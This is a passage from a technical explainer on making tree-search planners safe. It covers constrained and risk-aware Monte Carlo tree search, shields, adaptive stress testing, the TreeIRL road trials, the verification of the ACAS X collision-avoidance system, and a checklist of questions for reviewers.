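| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.93 | 13.72 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 11.0 | 9.83 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 7.14 | 5.26 |

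C-MCTS achieved a higher reward than CC-MCP with about a thousandth of the simulations. It also exceeded the cost limit in fewer episodes, although its average cost was closer to the limit.

The critic can be more accurate than the planner's own model. In one grid world, wind pushed the agent towards unsafe squares 30% of the time, but the planner's fast model left out the wind. CC-MCP took the windy route in some runs and incurred costs. C-MCTS avoided that route in all 100 test runs because its critic had learned from a simulator with a 25% chance of wind, which was close enough to the real rate.

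The method can also fail because, when the networks disagree too much, the planner ignores their prediction and keeps the branch. When Parthasarathy and colleagues made the planner ignore predictions after even small disagreements, the agent's average cost exceeded the limit. The agent also exceeded the limit when the training simulator overrated the rover's sensor, with errors of up to 32.5%. To avoid collisions, it would be safer to remove an action unless the critic predicts with high confidence that it is safe.

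### Limits on probability and on the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure instead of its expected cost:

$$\Pr(\text{a collision occurs during the run}) \leq \delta.$$

In the crossing, the average number of collisions per run equals the probability of a collision because a run can contain at most one. The two differ when an event happens more than once in a run. A robot that scrapes a rack twenty times in one run out of 400 averages 0.05 scrapes per run, but only 0.25% of its runs include a scrape.

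*ConstrainedZero* (2024) adds chance constraints to an AlphaZero-style search for POMDPs and uses a neural network to estimate the probability of failure. Kurečka and colleagues point out that it chooses a single action instead of a mixture. It should therefore wait at (near, 2) with a 5% limit, and it could always advance with a 10% limit.

Neither kind of limit takes account of how bad the worst runs are. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of damage costing 1 and another has a 0.1% chance of damage costing 100. Both have an expected cost of 0.1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) tells them apart by averaging the cost over only the worst outcomes. At a level of α = 0.99, it averages the worst 1%, which gives 1 for the first plan and 10 for the second. In general,

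$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\, du,$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)$ is the cost that a run stays at or below with probability $u$.

In the crossing, every collision has a cost of 1, so a CVaR constraint is equivalent to a stricter chance constraint. If the robot collides with probability $p$, the average cost in the worst 5% of runs is $p/0.05$, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting that average to 0.2 allows a collision probability of at most 1%. The robot can then advance in one run out of ten, for an expected reward of 3.07.

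Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, build CVaR into the UCT score. Their first planner, CVaR-MCTS, subtracts a weighted penalty for the amount by which an action's estimated tail cost exceeds the remaining budget, and increases the weight when the estimate is too high. Their second, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the estimate, where $N$ is the number of visits to the state, so the margin is larger for rarely visited states.

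The safety theorem for CVaR-MCTS assumes that the search's own estimate satisfies the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR then exceeds the limit by no more than ε, provided that every internal node has at least

$$\frac{4}{(1-\alpha)^2} \cdot \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

visits, where $K$ is the number of constraints. For one constraint with α = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 590,000 visits to each node. Zhang and colleagues report better safety and rewards than earlier methods in simulation, but a robot that can run only 100 simulations is far from being covered by the theorem.

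Another measure is easier to use in a tree. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, from January 2026, replaces the average cost with the entropic risk,

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta z}\right],$$

where $z$ is the total cost. A β near zero gives the ordinary average, and a larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes. The planner can calculate this risk one step at a time from the leaves to the root, which isn't possible for CVaR without extra information such as the remaining budget. The planner's estimate converges to the optimal risk, with an error that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ simulations. But the bound also contains a factor of $e^{2\beta R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible cost. For $R = 10$, the factor is about 7 at β = 0.1 and 403 at β = 0.3.

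Aversion to risk doesn't necessarily prevent collisions. If $z$ is the negative of the crossing robot's total reward and β is 0.1, a collision penalty of about 12.9 is enough to make the robot wait, compared with 44.75 for an ordinary planner. With no penalty, it still advances. If β is above about 0.51 and the number of rounds is unlimited, the robot advances however large the penalty is, despite a 10% chance of a crash. It does so because the weight on ever longer waits grows faster than their probability falls, which makes the risk of waiting infinite.

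### Forbidding actions with a shield

To enforce an invariant goal directly, the designer can add a shield based on the safe set. At each state, the search chooses only from the set of permitted actions, $\mathrm{Safe}(s)$:

$$\arg\max_{a \in \mathrm{Safe}(s)} \left[\, \text{mean}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}} \,\right].$$

At (near, 2), that set contains only "wait". The comparison with the other rules is then as follows, with rewards counted before any penalty.

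| Rule | Robot's choice at (near, 2) | Expected reward | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, or a penalty of 40 | advance | 7.1 | 10% |
| Penalty of 50 | wait | 2.625 | 0 |
| Expected cost at most 0.05 | advance in half of runs | 4.86 | 5% |
| CVaR at most 0.2 in the worst 5% of runs | advance in a tenth of runs | 3.07 | 1% |
| Shield | wait | 2.625 | 0 |

The penalty of 50 and the shield give the same result here, but the shield's choice doesn't depend on the forklift's probabilities, the horizon or the number of simulations.

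*Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (2020) proves that UCT's convergence guarantee still holds with this kind of pruning under two conditions. The shield must always leave at least one action and keep every environment reply to each action it leaves, and it must not remove the best action. A large enough penalty for failure ensures the second condition, because unsafe actions then score worse than safe ones. In the crossing, any penalty above 44.75 is large enough. The shield then leaves the optimal plan available and still protects the robot when the search has too few simulations to find the danger.

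A designer also has to decide where in the tree to apply the shield. Checking only the actions at the root takes less computation, but it can distort the values of the safe actions. At (near, 2), such a search would value waiting at 5.31, because its tree allows the robot to advance in the next round. The shield will block that advance too, so waiting is worth only 2.625. If the robot could also take a safe detour worth 4, it would wrongly choose to wait.

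Sheng, Parker and Feng compared the two designs in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023). They added shields to POMCP, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that represents the agent's knowledge as a sample of possible states. Their shields permit only actions after which the agent can still avoid every unsafe state and reach its goal with probability 1. They ran each planner ten times on each problem, with 40,000 simulations per decision.

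| Problem | Average visits to unsafe states, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, shield at the root | Return, shield throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles, 37 states | 1.0 | 978.9 | 929.9 | 968.1 |
| Refuelling, 272 states | 20.4 | 861.4 | 795.9 | 939.9 |
| Refuelling, 470 states | 40.0 | 741.9 | −261.6 | 904.5 |
| Sampling rocks, 4,157 states | 0.7 | 1,001.1 | 492.6 | 1,020.9 |

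Both designs reduced visits to unsafe states to zero. Shielding the whole search also gave a higher return than shielding only the root, and beat the unshielded planner in three of these four problems. In the larger refuelling problem, the root-only shield kept the robot safe but left it with a negative return.

Computing the shield is the main obstacle. Sheng and colleagues allowed an hour for it, which was not enough for a refuelling problem with 1,081 states or a rock problem with about 37,000. Splitting the map into rooms and computing a shield for each made it possible to handle 1.2 million states. However, splitting can rule out some safe states, and in the largest problem the return fell from 1,008 to 540. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (2022) gives an exact method for agents with limited resources, but its running time grows as $2^S$ for $S$ states.

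Faster shields can give weaker protection. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) tested a shield in Pac-Man that was too slow to run at every node. Used only at the root, it kept Pac-Man safe in 90% of games. A neural network trained to imitate it was fast enough to use throughout the tree, but kept Pac-Man safe in 71% of games when used only at the root. The original shield may have failed in the other 10% because shields of this kind check only a fixed number of steps ahead.

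### What a shield takes for granted

Like minimax, a shield protects only against the environment moves in its model. If the forklift can occasionally move three cells, advancing from (near, 3) is no longer safe, but a shield built from the original rules still allows it.

Safety also depends on what the agent can observe. The shields that Sheng and colleagues added to POMCP check only a sample of the states the agent might be in, so they can miss a dangerous one. If the true state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 independently drawn states will miss it 37% of the time.

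*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a rover whose plans come from a foundation model. As long as its observations are sound, the rover takes no hazardous action, no matter how often the planner makes mistakes or how many errors its records contain. In the same tests, a simpler rule called FF-Replan acted at all 21 of its decision points, and eight of those actions were hazardous. Six were attempts to hand an object to an occupied stand, and two removed equipment from a live power bay.

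If no action is completely safe, a strict shield blocks everything. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) instead studies shields that keep the probability of failure below a limit. Checking each action separately isn't enough to enforce that limit. A shield that allowed any action with at most a 10% risk would let the robot advance at (near, 2) every time, and over ten such crossings the chance of at least one collision would be 65%. The paper therefore compares shields by both the overall risk and the share of actions they still allow. For two of its designs, that share ranged from 16% to 99% across problems.

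### Can reinforcement learning respect an invariant?

Sifakis argues that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from the rewards it receives, "cannot account for invariant goals". His reasons are that standard methods maximise expected return and that a trained agent may break a constraint in a state it has never seen. The three works he cites for this date from 2013 to 2016.

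The argument holds for standard reinforcement learning in practice. With a collision penalty of 40, even a perfectly trained robot would drive out at (near, 2). A penalty above 44.75 would make the best policy collision-free, so in principle reward can express an invariant. But the designer would have to know how large to make the penalty, and the robot would have to learn the best policy exactly, probably after many collisions.

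Constrained learning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) notes that an agent can't learn an accurate model of danger without encountering some, and that the constrained Markov decision process framework therefore allows a limited number of violations during training. The paper's system, SPOWL, learns a cautious policy and a world model together. SPOWL follows a plan from the model only if the model predicts at least as much reward as from the cautious policy, at no greater safety cost. Otherwise, it follows the policy.

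Latyshev and colleagues report near-zero violations across a range of simulated robot-control tasks. That is a strong result for a learned system, but a rule never to collide allows no violations at all, and the costs and values their system uses are learned predictions. Sifakis is right that constrained learning does not guarantee safety.

Shielded learning is a counterexample. The agent learns by trial and error but chooses only from the actions that the shield permits. It therefore keeps the invariant during and after training, even in states it has never seen, as long as the shield's model covers them. Sheng and colleagues cite work from 2023 that used such shields for reinforcement learning under partial observability.

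The shield is computed from a model, using essentially the method that Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis described in 1995. Sifakis's claim is therefore too broad if it covers every system that uses reinforcement learning, but this exception supports his wider argument for combining learning with symbolic methods.

Combining search with safety constraints is harder when the model also has to be learned from data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses agents that learn from a fixed set of records, without further trial and error. If those records show the forklift sometimes moving two cells but never three, a three-cell move may still be possible.

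## Testing whether the planner is safe enough to use

If the records contain no three-cell move, we can still put an upper limit on how often one is likely to happen. The same calculation applies when deciding whether to accept a finished planner after a run of tests without failures.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

If a failure has probability $p$ in each independent trial, $n$ trials all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, just as random test games can all miss a rare rule. To claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

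$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \geq \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

About 30 crossings without a collision show that the robot collides in fewer than 10% of runs, and 3,000 show that it collides in fewer than 0.1%. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed to show a collision rate below $p$ rises to about 4.7/$p$. These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use, and a major change to the planner can mean starting the count again.

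Sifakis wants failure rates of around 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour for safety-critical tasks, which he considers "currently impossible to achieve with AI components". Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure. One robot working day and night would need 34,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 34 years. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so all those aircraft together would need about four years.

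Some real systems do fail this rarely. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours. But that rate reflects a whole system of flight routes, controllers, pilots and warning devices, built up over decades, and nobody established it by testing one component before use.

The same formula applies to the search inside the planner. The planner must simulate an action 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a reply that has probability 0.1, and about 3,000 times for a reply that has probability 0.001.

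### Making failures common in the simulator

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated tests needed by making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting the estimate. Suppose the forklift moves two cells in only 0.1% of rounds, and a tester wants to know how often a robot that always advances from (near, 2) collides. The tester can raise that probability to 50% in the simulator and count each collision as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision. A thousand runs then estimate the collision rate to within about 3%, which would take about a million runs with ordinary simulation.

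The correction is accurate only if the probability it uses is accurate. If the forklift really moves two cells in 1% of rounds, the estimate is ten times too low, however many runs the tester adds. Katz and colleagues describe models of how aircraft behave near each other, which researchers fitted to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. There may be too little data for new kinds of aircraft, in which case the modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

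### Searching for failures

A tester can also use a planner to attack the planner. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), Monte Carlo tree search chooses the environment's moves, and the system under test is part of the simulator. The search tries to maximise

$$\sum_t \ln p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

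where $p(x_t)$ is the likelihood of the environment's move at step $t$, $R_E$ is a reward for causing a failure, and $d$ is how far the system was from failing. The distance guides the search towards near misses, and the likelihood makes it prefer failures that could plausibly happen.

In the two-cell lane, such a tester could make the forklift hit a robot that sets off at 3 by moving the forklift one cell and then two, or two and then one. Each sequence has probability 0.03, so the tester would choose either over moving the forklift two cells twice, which has probability 0.01.

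Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They had only the compiled program, so their search controlled the simulator by choosing its random seeds. The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 two-aircraft starting positions and 25 of 100 three-aircraft ones. Ordinary random simulation found none in a two-aircraft comparison with equal computing time.

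The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions already favoured near collisions and most of the failures required very unlikely manoeuvres, such as a sudden climb towards another aircraft just before passing it. A search that finds no failures also proves little, because the tester may have missed one.

The most useful discovery was a rare failure involving three aircraft. Each pair exchanges messages so that one climbs and the other descends. In the failure, all three received conflicting messages, so they followed the same climb rate and gained no separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

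Stress testing can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not, and found 28. Another 2,700 searches for the reverse found 39. An average safety score would hide the 28 cases in which the newer system was worse.

Other researchers have applied the method to flight-planning software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that tree search found more failures than random simulation or an adaptive form of importance sampling, and that the failures it found were more severe and relatively more likely. A program built to cause failures can expose weaknesses that ordinary use doesn't, as happened with KataGo.

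### TreeIRL on the road

In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first planner based on Monte Carlo tree search to drive on public roads. They work at Motional, a driverless-car company, and tested the planner in Las Vegas.

The search controls only the car's speed along its lane. Every half second of simulated time, it picks one of five rates at which to change the acceleration. It looks eight seconds ahead, which gives 5<sup>16</sup>, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. The planner runs 400 simulations and keeps 100 promising sequences. A neural network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like one.

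A search that used a learned policy throughout took 912 milliseconds, far over the 100-millisecond limit. Replacing the policy with a simple formula for following the car ahead reduced the search time to 10 milliseconds.

The planner uses only the most likely predicted path for each other road user, and that path doesn't change in response to what the car does, so this tree has no branches for the environment. Collisions carry a penalty that grows with the difference in speed, which makes avoiding them part of the score rather than a hard constraint.

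Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with the tree search alone and with DriveIRL, which uses the same kind of network to score a fixed set of trajectories. DriveIRL-Safe adds a filter that removes trajectories likely to cause a collision.

| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions per scenario (7,051 scenarios) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
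| Same, when another car cuts in sharply (134 scenarios) | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Front collisions per run, simulating the car's full software (717 runs) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Miles driven on the road | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per report of driving too slowly | over 115.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |
| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

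Most of the scenarios are easy, so the first row can't distinguish the planners. The hard cut-ins show clearer differences, although TreeIRL's 0.19 and DriveIRL-Safe's 0.16 are only about four collisions apart. In both simulators, the other cars repeat recorded movements whatever the planner does. A car that brakes earlier than the original driver may therefore be hit from behind, where real traffic would have slowed down. For this reason, the team treated rear collisions as a sign of slow driving.

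On the road, a safety driver takes over before a collision can happen, so the main measure is how often the driver takes over. TreeIRL's figure corresponds to 15 takeovers, which is consistent with a true rate between one per 11 miles and one per 32 miles. None of the 15 involved a car cutting in or the car ahead. By the 3/$p$ rule, this shows only that takeovers of these two kinds happen less than once in about 90 miles.

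On the road, DriveIRL's rate of safety takeovers was about 12.5 times TreeIRL's. Tomov and colleagues describe the improvement in safety as close to two orders of magnitude, which is true of failures to keep a safe distance from the car ahead but not of safety takeovers overall. The team re-simulated the takeovers and found that many would not have ended in a collision. Assuming the average speed in their simulations, about 20 miles an hour, TreeIRL still needed a takeover roughly once an hour. The trials are good evidence that TreeIRL drives better than the alternatives, but they don't provide evidence that it could drive without a person ready to intervene.

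The trials also exposed a timing fault. The search assumes the car has already carried out its previous command. When the team paired it with slower software for smoothing the trajectory, the search ran several times before the car responded. It commanded harder braking each time, and by the time the smoothing software caught up, the plan had become a sudden stop. With faster smoothing software, the car went 1.49 miles between abrupt brakings instead of 0.60 when using the tree search alone.

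### How ACAS X makes its decisions

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, which large airliners have carried since the 1990s. Both systems recommend manoeuvres to the pilot, such as climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. TCAS follows hand-written rules. ACAS X instead looks up its answer in a table, which its developers computed in advance in four steps, as Katz and colleagues explain:

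1. They described an encounter by the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Reducing all the horizontal motion to one number keeps the table manageable.
2. They assigned probabilities to the environment's moves. The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
3. They set a large cost for a near collision and small costs for giving advice, strengthening it or reversing it. A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
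4. They worked backwards from the moment of closest approach and stored the expected value of each piece of advice in each state.

This is expectimax, calculated before take-off. In flight, the system averages the table's values over the states that fit its sensor readings and picks the best advice. Because near collisions are penalized rather than forbidden, the system sometimes gives no advice when a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending would prevent it.

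In Lee and colleagues' summary of the official simulations, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. It also gave 52% fewer alerts. The developers also flew 279 scripted encounters, which were mainly useful for checking the simulator and finding problems to fix. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, they would have shown only that the failure probability was below about 1.1%.

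### What the proofs cover

Checking the table entry by entry would involve at least half a trillion cases. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead proved a theorem about each piece of advice. They worked out the positions and speeds from which following the advice can't lead to a near collision, and checked the proof with a theorem prover. They then compared these safe regions with the table's recommendations.

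For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 knots. One pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, stays level for five seconds, and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft has gained 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the advice, and in that time the gap has closed by 17,800 feet. The advice is safe only if it comes when the aircraft are more than about three nautical miles apart.

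The comparison confirmed that parts of the table were safe and found entries where following the advice could lead to a near collision. The team reported these entries to the developers. Some may have been false alarms, because the method rejected any advice that wasn't safe to follow forever, even if ACAS X would have changed it in time. A later version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), accepted advice that the system could still correct as well, and also found unexpected behaviour.

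The proofs assume perfect sensors, a pilot who responds within a fixed time, and a single other aircraft that flies in a straight line. They also leave out corrections that ACAS X makes to the table's values in flight. The proofs did not cover the conflict between three aircraft, although Lee and colleagues found it in a prototype from the same development run that Jeannin and colleagues had analysed.

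Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game and proved that the pilot has a response that avoids a near collision whatever the other aircraft does, provided that the encounter starts in a safe region and the other aircraft's manoeuvres stay within limits. In the vertical case, one condition is

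$$a_{\max} \geq a_{\text{lo}} + c,$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the greatest vertical acceleration available to the pilot, $a_{\text{lo}}$ is the acceleration that the advice requires, and $c$ is the most the other aircraft can use. If $a_{\text{lo}}$ and $c$ are both a quarter of gravity, the pilot needs half of gravity. No proof could remove this kind of limit, because a sufficiently agile aircraft can always force a collision. The theorem also shows only that a safe response exists. The pilot still has to fly it.

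Proofs take a lot of work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the earlier ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and offers a way to derive the safe regions automatically. But a proof can be reused after a change that would make old test results hard to rely on. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transferred the ACAS X theorem to a rewritten formula for the safe region without repeating the whole proof.

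### A monitor and a simple fallback

A full planner may be too complicated to verify, but a designer can pair it with a simple fallback controller and prove that the fallback is safe. A run-time monitor checks each action before the machine carries it out. If $B$ is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the invariant goals, the monitor allows action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$f(s,a,e) \in B \quad \text{for every environment move } e.$$

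Otherwise the fallback takes over. This works like a shield, but the designer only has to analyse one fixed policy instead of solving the whole game.

The fallback determines how much freedom the planner keeps. If the crossing robot's fallback is to stop, stopping is safe on the near side but not in the lane while a forklift is still coming, so the monitor lets the robot set off only after the forklift has gone. If the fallback is to wait on the near side but keep moving in the lane, the monitor also allows a start at (near, 3), and it then permits exactly the same actions as the full safe-set calculation.

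Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues describe a verified controller of this kind. It monitors the primary controller and intervenes only at the last moment when it can still guarantee safety. The longer the delays, the earlier it must intervene. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop. A delay of 247 milliseconds, the longest that Tomov and colleagues measured with their slower smoothing software, adds 3.7 metres.

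The fallback must also always have a safe action available, because a filter can reject every candidate trajectory, as the one in DriveIRL-Safe sometimes did.

In principle, a planner and a monitor together can meet a safety target that neither could meet alone. If the planner fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those failures, the combined failure rate is 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour. Testing them separately takes about 30,000 failure-free hours for the planner and 30,000 successful interventions for the monitor, while testing the combined system directly would take about 300 million hours.

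The calculation is valid only if the two layers fail independently. If 1% of the planner's failures come from a camera fault that also blinds the monitor, the combined rate is at least 10<sup>-6</sup>, a hundred times the target. Aircraft collision avoidance is kept separate from air traffic control for this reason.

People also have to know which layer to obey. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Pilots must now follow TCAS when the two conflict. Pilots who get too many false alarms can come to distrust the system and ignore that rule, which is one reason ACAS X assigns a penalty to each alert.

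### Questions for a reviewer

A bad answer to an early question in this list makes the later ones less useful.

1. Is the thing that must never happen a rule or a penalty? A planner that trades collisions against time may change its choice in a dangerous state when the reviewer adjusts the penalty or the horizon.
2. Which environment moves does the model leave out? Look for events in the operating records that the model treats as impossible, since no guarantee covers them.
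3. Did the developers test the model in the states that the planner visits? Real rewards that fall short of the predicted ones suggest that it is exploiting the model's errors.
4. What is the rarest reply that the search can be expected to find? If the search can miss a disastrous one, the preferred action may change with the random seed or the budget.
5. Has anyone seriously tried to make the planner fail? Ordinary tests can miss a weakness that an adversarial search finds quickly. The reviewer can plant a known fault, and if the tester doesn't find it, a clean report from that tester means little.
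6. Does the planner know what the machine has actually done? Delays can make it plan from a state that no longer exists. The signs are a growing gap between planned and measured speed, and sudden corrections.
7. What happens when every option looks unsafe? A filter without a proven fallback can leave the machine with nothing safe to do. The logs will show moments when the filter rejected everything.
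8. What do the planner and the monitor share? A common sensor, model or power supply can disable both. Disconnect each shared part in a test and check whether the monitor still intervenes.
9. Do the test hours support the claimed failure rate? After clean tests of this version, a claimed rate below 3 divided by the number of hours needs other evidence, such as a proof or independent layers. A further warning sign is that the hours come from an older version or an easier environment.
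10. Who will notice the first near miss after deployment? Conditions change, and an assumption that held during testing can stop holding. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every manoeuvre they recommend so that investigators can study the pattern. A rise in interventions is an early sign of trouble, but only if someone is recording them.
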